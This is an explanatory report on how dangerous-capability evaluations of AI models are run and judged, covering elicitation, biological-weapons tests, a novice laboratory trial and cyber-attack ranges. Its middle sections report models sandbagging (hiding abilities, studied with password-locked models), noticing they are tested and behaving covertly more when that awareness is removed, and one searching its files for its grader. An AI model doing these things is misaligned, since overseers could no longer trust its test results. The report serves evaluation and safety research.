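METR (2024) found much smaller gains from tools on 195 general tasks for AI agents. GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30 percent with the same simple agent software. METR then added more tools, improved the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight actions at every step. The score rose to 38 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR's simple agent could already run commands and Python code, so the later tools were refinements. Two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than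 the simple one, so a tester who uses a ready-made agent may lower the score by accident.

Earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had put many such techniques on a common scale. They asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

> compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

The gain from a technique is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C*′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match it. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Getting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, although each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

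A fivefold gain is larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute that Anthropic's policies allowed between tests, and it requires no new large training run. But these estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results. A technique that helps with arithmetic may also not help with biology. Recent models already reason in writing and use tools routinely, so a tester today probably wouldn't get the same gains.

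### More attempts and more computing time

Giving a model longer to work costs more than rewriting a prompt, but skipping it has become harder to justify. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that the newest models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold.

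AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the closest to real danger. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Low limits also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

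Individual runs are fairly cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeats. An attacker can afford repeats too, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at $10 a run costs about $200 per success.

Extra computing time helps some tasks much more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the limits on five benchmarks outside cyber security and averaged the gains over six models.

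| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

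The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them.

Letting a model submit more than one answer added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Testers should therefore consider what feedback an attacker would get. Someone writing an exploit can immediately see whether it works, while a novice following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring overstates how much the model would help a user who can't recognise the right answer.

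To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

> growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counted as levelling off. To meet that threshold, the last doubling of the budget has to add less than 0.3 points. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still gaining faster than this at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget were lower bounds.

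To find out whether a token limit caused a model's failures, testers have to raise the limit and run the tests again, because counting the runs that hit it isn't enough. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench security tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more helped on Cybench, though unevenly, while on a benchmark of defensive work the most expensive runs were not always the best.

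### Versions trained to help

A model that refuses to answer a question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Suppose a developer has promised to act if its model scores 70 percent. The model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets three-quarters of the others right, so it scores 30 percent. Without the refusals, it might score 75 percent, which is above the developer's threshold.

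Refusals matter for judging how safe a released product is, but they are weak evidence of what the model can't do, because users find jailbreaks and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which they have trained to comply with any request. Skipping this step is most misleading for biology and cyberattacks, where safety training targets the same kinds of questions as the tests. Removing open refusals may not be enough, since a model can comply but give a poor answer.

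The most demanding step is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so someone who stole the weights could often afford it. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers underestimate the danger if they never build and test such versions. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and OpenAI's published reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. One commenter, whose team had begun planning dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the work would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

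Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people keep building better agent software for it. The essay's author agreed but replied that companies sometimes already have a specialised version for some field and don't seem to test that either.

A developer that keeps its weights secure and sells no fine-tuning service could also reasonably object that ordinary customers will never use the fine-tuned version. If either condition fails, an attacker could make the same version. It is often unclear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught a new one, but the risk is about the same either way if a thief could afford the same training. The fine-tuned version needs strong security of its own, because the developer has deliberately made it more dangerous.

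### Testing the elicitation method itself

Developers can test an elicitation method in advance by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to answer at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure how much ability was hidden by using the password, and then they tried to recover that ability without it.

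When the task needed a long answer, such as a computer program, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the model's ability to solve other kinds, even some locked with a different password. When testers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often worked.

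The quality of the examples limited the result. With examples from a weaker model, the locked model performed better than the weaker model but did not reach its own full ability. This limit matters most for abilities beyond those of any human expert, since nobody can write good examples of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. To cause false alarms, it also trained odd habits, such as using double negatives, into some of the models, whether or not they were sandbagging. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, at first without training the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three honest models.

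Score gains from better prompts did not reliably distinguish sandbaggers from honest models. Even unrelated prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores, and one sandbagger gained less from prompting than some honest models did. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden ability. Training on a single correct answer from the same test recovered all of it in both sandbaggers, but the investigators had only 80 more hours, which was not enough time to apply this method to tasks that involved tools. They therefore failed to confirm that the second model was sandbagging, because it hid its ability only on a task that involved tools.

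The same training raised honest models' scores by up to 10 points on ordinary tests, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been hiding something. It raised one sandbagger's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. This is a serious problem for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, but it matters less to a developer that only wants to know how much its model could do after training.

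Some methods work on the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that one such method recovered as much capability as fine-tuning did from password-locked models. The method recovered nothing from models with a stronger lock, which changes how the model represents the problem internally as well as what it writes. Some internal methods compare a model's honest state with its sandbagging state. The easy way to get the honest state is to supply the password, but a real evaluator wouldn't have it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that getting the honest state by writing the opening of the model's answer for it recovered part of the ability.

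Success in these experiments shows that a method can unlock a password-locked model. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. They tested ten models, on questions with clear answers. Recovering a hidden ability also doesn't show how much the model would gain from better tools. Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that can't recover an ability known to be there gives little reason to trust a low score.

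### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) says that his team at Apollo Research first saw this happen spontaneously with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that an experimental OpenAI model showed awareness of being evaluated in 2 percent of cases early in a long run of reinforcement learning and in 20.6 percent late in the run. The later version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

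This has not reversed in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of awareness that it was being evaluated, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, ended its training at a similar level even though Anthropic trained it differently. In another experiment, Apollo Research removed every example that mentioned evaluation from one stage of training, and awareness still rose.

These figures count only awareness that a model writes down. As Hobbhahn points out, nobody knows how many of the other 80 percent of cases involve awareness that the model doesn't express.

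A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research deleted passages of a model's reasoning in which it had noticed the test, then let it continue, and the model behaved covertly more often. When Apollo inserted such passages into other reasoning, covert behaviour fell. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

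These experiments measured how models behave, not how well they do on dangerous-capability tests, and a model that behaves better under observation won't necessarily hide what it can do. But AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. Awareness of being tested can also raise scores, since a model that finds the grading program may pass without having the ability. METR checks suspicious runs for this.

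More realistic tests help, but whether a test seems realistic depends on what the model treats as true. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected the premise that a model called o4 existed, and Apollo Research had to rewrite a test before o4-mini treated it as plausible. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only teach models to stop mentioning that they suspect a test.

### Judging a published claim

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of which techniques worked and which failed. Testers should fix obvious failures, such as an agent that stalls on a long output. They should avoid tuning their prompts on the tasks used for the final score, because that would inflate the score. METR's evaluation guide adds checks that the results are meaningful and advice on allowing for abilities that the testers didn't bring out.

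A reader can ask the following about any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability:

- Which version did the developer test? An early snapshot or a model that refuses questions can score far below the finished model's ability.
- What tools and agent software did the model have, and did they do at least as well as a simple public agent?
- How many tokens, attempts and hours did each task allow, and was the score still rising at the limit? *CT0* (2026), which presents a cyber security model, notes that published scores often leave out the details needed to reconstruct them.
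- Did anyone read the failed runs and separate real inability from refusals, crashes and misunderstood instructions?
- Did the developer fine-tune the model on similar tasks, using good examples? If not, the result says little about someone who steals the weights.
- Has the same elicitation method recovered a hidden ability from a comparable model on comparable tasks?
- How often did the model mention that it might be in a test, and did its score change when the testers made the test more realistic?
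- Which attacker did the testers have in mind? A budget that suits a lone novice is too small for a well-funded group.
- How far below the threshold was the score, and is that margin larger than the gains that better elicitation has produced on similar tasks?

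## How biological-weapons tests fared

Developers first applied a dangerous-capability threshold's safeguards to products because of concerns about biology. By then, most of the early biology tests had become too easy for models, in some cases before the evaluators had published them.

### From microbiology questions to laboratory work

In one of the first measurements, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent over those two years, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI opened only in November 2023, so it was measuring progress that had already happened. It gave no expert score for comparison.

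Its next test was the harder one that Righetti cited, on which the best models matched PhD students. The UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, describes more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Some included misconceptions a novice might have, which a model had to notice to answer properly. Of five publicly available models, three did about as well as human specialists, one did slightly worse, and one gave incomplete answers more often. The test therefore had no lead time. AISI concluded that it had been measuring knowledge retrieval, and started work on longer practical tasks and on uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

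The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the dates at which models passed AISI's later tests.

| Task | Expert score | When a model first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Written advice on failed experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a workable laboratory protocol | No expert score given (pass mark 5 out of 10) | Late 2024 |
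| Advice on failed experiments, using photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

AISI then tried some of the models' instructions in a real laboratory and found them feasible. It also ran a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the group with a model would have.

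Models had overtaken scientists on one troubleshooting test but not on another. In 2024, models had done much worse than researchers on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse. OpenAI made it harder by turning 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, and had 19 PhD scientists answer them. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model OpenAI tested, including o3, scored below the median scientist's 42 percent. But the same models all beat the average human score of 40 percent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions.

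ProtocolQA may not measure what an attacker needs. FutureHouse made the questions by inserting errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a real attacker could look up the correct version. In the same analysis, written for the research group Epoch AI, they found that the usual multiple-choice biology tests were largely saturated by June 2025, with one exception.

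### The Virology Capabilities Test

The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. The designers left out explicitly hazardous material.

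Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent overall and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions in each expert's own field. The median forecaster had expected models to reach this level only after 2030. The test's designers noted that publicly available models had overtaken experts many months before they could use the test to confirm it. They called for strong biosecurity safeguards on the next generation of models, with exemptions only for researchers at institutions with proper biosafety standards.

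Ho and Berg considered VCT substantially more informative than the other public tests because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. But they hesitated to conclude from it that a model could help an amateur, because experts wrote the questions in expert vocabulary, and a novice may not know that anything has gone wrong. The experts' low score is also hard to interpret, since the questions may be extremely difficult or specialists may disagree about some of the answers.

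Developers still use VCT. In May 2026, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that an open model designed for programming scored about the same as the human experts and no higher than other open models. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave results for the 107 questions without images, on which experts score 21.1 percent, and ranked Beam among the best models. Developers can still use VCT to compare models, but they can't use it to rule out the capability, because a leading model will no longer fail it.

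SecureBio has also built a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with the pathogens that biosecurity experts think are most likely to interest a weapon-maker. It is more relevant to biological weapons than the Virology Capabilities Test, but it is still a test of knowledge.

### Two precautionary decisions

No results from 2024 led Anthropic to go beyond its basic ASL-2 protections, under which it released every model until May 2025. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. This was a precautionary trigger, meaning that Anthropic applied the threshold's safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, although no one had shown that the model had it. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the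 threshold.

The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 describes questioning by outside experts, long virology tasks, troubleshooting with images, several sets of biology questions, and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

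Readers could not check much of this evidence. In the planning trial, people using only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic would have seen significant additional risk if the model raised that score fivefold, to 125 percent. That might make sense if scores could exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable for a test about weapons, but publishing the range would not help anyone make a weapon.

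Anthropic also had no evidence from novices doing laboratory work. It acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on its tests would translate into the real world, and said it was relying on a probabilistic model and had funded longer studies. Sceptics could therefore still argue that making a weapon depends on manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought the published tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to make a weapon. But they largely agreed with the decision, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had a better test that could rule it out.

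Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on them then because it expected that a model released soon might. Because of this early work, an ambiguous result did not delay the release for months. Anthropic had filters ready that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It designed them to stop extended help with a weapons project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

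OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* defines the threshold as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm, and states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do so. SecureBio had tested the system externally, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing potentially dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

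OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence (OpenAI, *GPT-5*). Both companies had many signs that their models knew enough to advise a novice, but neither had shown that a novice could use the advice. Their policies did not require that proof, and Anthropic's explicitly required it to act unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If either company had waited for a definitive test in 2025, it would have released its model with weaker protections, because nobody had finished such a test.

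It is harder to tell whether the safeguards met the promised standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the release, criticized OpenAI for not stating whether it had put its High-level security controls in place. It also considered the standard too vague for outsiders to have disproved the claim even if OpenAI had made it. The evidence about jailbreaks is better. AISI tried to get biological-weapons help from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. Protections had improved a great deal, but AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

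### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While the two companies were making these decisions, a nonprofit called Active Site was preparing the kind of experiment they lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Righetti, who had called for such tests in 2024, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

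From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers gave each of them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus. The other two tested basic measurement skills.

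Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
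| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. On the cell task, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. Participants with access to models also finished that task about six days sooner.

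Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could lower the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. They put the probability that access helps at all at 85.5 percent.

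The group with models also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started without helping many more of them finish in eight weeks.

Transcripts suggest why. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although models had already outperformed experts at troubleshooting from images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with access came to think the models helped less, and those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

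The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence that a high score on a biology test overstates what a novice can do with the model. It is much weaker evidence that the models of 2025 were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

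The upper limit of 2.62 also needs careful interpretation, because it describes a typical task and the ratio for an easy task can't be large. More than half of the internet group grew the cells, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. A model could make a bigger difference to a step at which nearly everybody fails, and that may be the step that currently stops an attacker.

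The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than usual. It was harder in other ways, since participants could work only during scheduled sessions over eight weeks and had no special motive. A determined group might spend a year, learn to question the models better, or build software around them. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

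AISI, by contrast, reports from unpublished studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between model use and success on the cell task. AISI has given no numbers or details, and its correlation could arise because keener participants both ask more questions and work harder. Its claim is a reason to want another trial, but not to disregard Hong and colleagues' trial.

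The trial was also out of date by the time it was published. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They got GPT-5 only on the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends repeating such studies regularly. No laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 appears to have been published.

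### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
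| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure. Forecasters had also underestimated how soon models would match experts on VCT's written questions, and overestimated how much this would help a novice in the lab. Developers that rely on expert opinion to judge how much real danger a test score implies should therefore allow for large errors.

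Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the result and again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Only 26 of them lowered their estimate, while 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Most evidently saw the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

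Parry and colleagues also asked respondents which future result would change their minds. If a repeat found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. This is close to what Righetti wanted, a test whose meaning people agree on before they see the result. The respondents did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

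### Whether a test for novel weapons exists

Anthropic's 2026 thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with non-novel weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the predecessor to this threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons, where a model would do the work of a leading specialist for a well-funded team.

Novices are the wrong people to test for CB-2, but there is little evidence about anyone else. Even for known weapons, people with some training may be the first to become dangerous with a model's help, because they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested such people, so the existing evidence comes from written work. In Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for dealing with the technical problems in a catastrophic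 biological scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, and none of the plans was fully viable.

Anthropic tested for ASL-4 dangers before it expected to find them. Its May 2025 evaluations of Opus 4 included expert questioning aimed at that level, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not need protections beyond ASL-3. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

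Those two statements are compatible, since a model can speed up a capable team without replacing its best scientist. But the line between them depends on expert judgement. Anthropic has published no score that marks that line, and outsiders cannot tell how close Mythos 5 came to crossing it. Anthropic has called this kind of uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity" and given it as a reason for changing its policy.

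A test for CB-2 is also harder to build than one for CB-1. The model would be replacing a leading specialist, and enough of these specialists would be hard to recruit for a human benchmark. Nobody can safely produce a reference solution, because that would mean designing a new weapon. Evaluators could use harmless research problems of similar difficulty, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments, but they would have to show that success at those problems is necessary for success at the dangerous one.

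The public tests don't fill the gap. VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test both cover laboratory work that specialists already know how to do, and Active Site's trial used an established procedure. Companies and governments may have better tests they keep secret for good reasons. But on the public evidence, evaluators have only partial tests for novel weapons and haven't agreed what result would show that a model had crossed the threshold, even though the best models already give substantial help to the kind of team the threshold describes.

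## How cyber-attack tests fared

Cyber-attack skills are easier to test than biology skills because evaluators can give a model a simulated company network to attack, and a program can check how far it gets. AISI built a test of this kind before any model could pass it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's first automated cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable server and finds a hidden piece of text. A program can grade them instantly, but Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the institute was moving on from them. Most of the challenges used one operating system and a handful of machines that could all reach one another, with few false leads. They rarely included the monitoring that companies use to catch intruders, and Ghanem thought an attacker's ability to avoid that monitoring was probably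 the first thing to check.

AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. Existing ranges didn't suit its purpose because they were designed to train people or test older kinds of AI, and they often limited what a player could try. Ghanem suspected that few realistic ranges existed because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

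The Last Ones, one of these ranges, is the 32-step attack that AISI scores by how many steps the model completes. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues describe the steps as grouped into nine milestones.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber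 capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

The attempts were also more uneven than the average number of steps suggests. In April, Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three complete runs. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only at a typical run could have concluded that little had changed, even though the model could now finish the attack.

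AISI probably had no more than 14 months of lead time. In February 2025 it was still working out how to build its ranges, and it may have started The Last Ones later. By late March 2026 it had published results for seven models on its first two ranges, weeks before Mythos Preview finished one of them. The Last Ones still gave AISI more warning than its early biology questions, because AISI could watch models improve before any of them passed. The best models could already answer the biology questions as well as specialists when AISI first reported the results.

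Opus 4.6 got halfway through the steps in February, and another model finished them in April. A team that waited for a model to get halfway before starting on a harder test would have had about two months to build it.

### What came after The Last Ones

The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm, so completing it does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The monitoring Ghanem had wanted was still missing when models passed the test. AISI could no longer use The Last Ones to rule out dangerous ability in the strongest models, and had no harder version ready to measure the extent of that ability.

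It did have a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the failure gave little information about industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first. By May, the newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who tested each model only once would have missed this improvement.

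AISI then began developing new ranges and adding active defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* independently recommends testing against active defenders. AISI was trying out a new range in July 2026, but it does not appear to have published results from a range with active defences by late October.

Other evaluators have moved to real software. In FrontierCyber, a test from the security firm Irregular, a model receives a goal and a current, off-the-shelf product to attack, with no planted flaws. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra completed 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed 14 and 15 percent.

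A success on real software is much more convincing than one on a simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the product may have no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed. Rating the difficulty of the tasks is also hard without a known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on tasks rated easy than on those rated medium, so the ratings may not have matched the real difficulty.

The Last Ones remains useful for testing weaker models, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Across all its cyber tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones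 by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

If that gap holds, an open model could match Mythos Preview's April result between August and November 2026. AISI warned that the gap might not hold, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large improvements. Cost would not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. Defenders can therefore still use a test that has become too easy for the best models to see when an ability is about to become available to everyone.

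### Three trends in six months

AISI also tracks time horizons on a set of cyber tasks that each test a single skill. It uses an 80 percent success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

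A government or company deciding when to have its defences ready has little to use besides these figures, though AISI did not offer them as predictions. Suppose that in November 2025 a team judged the danger level to be three doublings above the best model's.

| Doubling time | Expected arrival | Time left in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November estimate) | November 2027 | 21 months |
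| 4.7 months (February estimate) | January 2027 | 11 months |

The revision shortens the schedule by ten months. If the team needed 12 months to prepare and hadn't started, it was already behind schedule in February. Two months later, even the revised date looked too optimistic.

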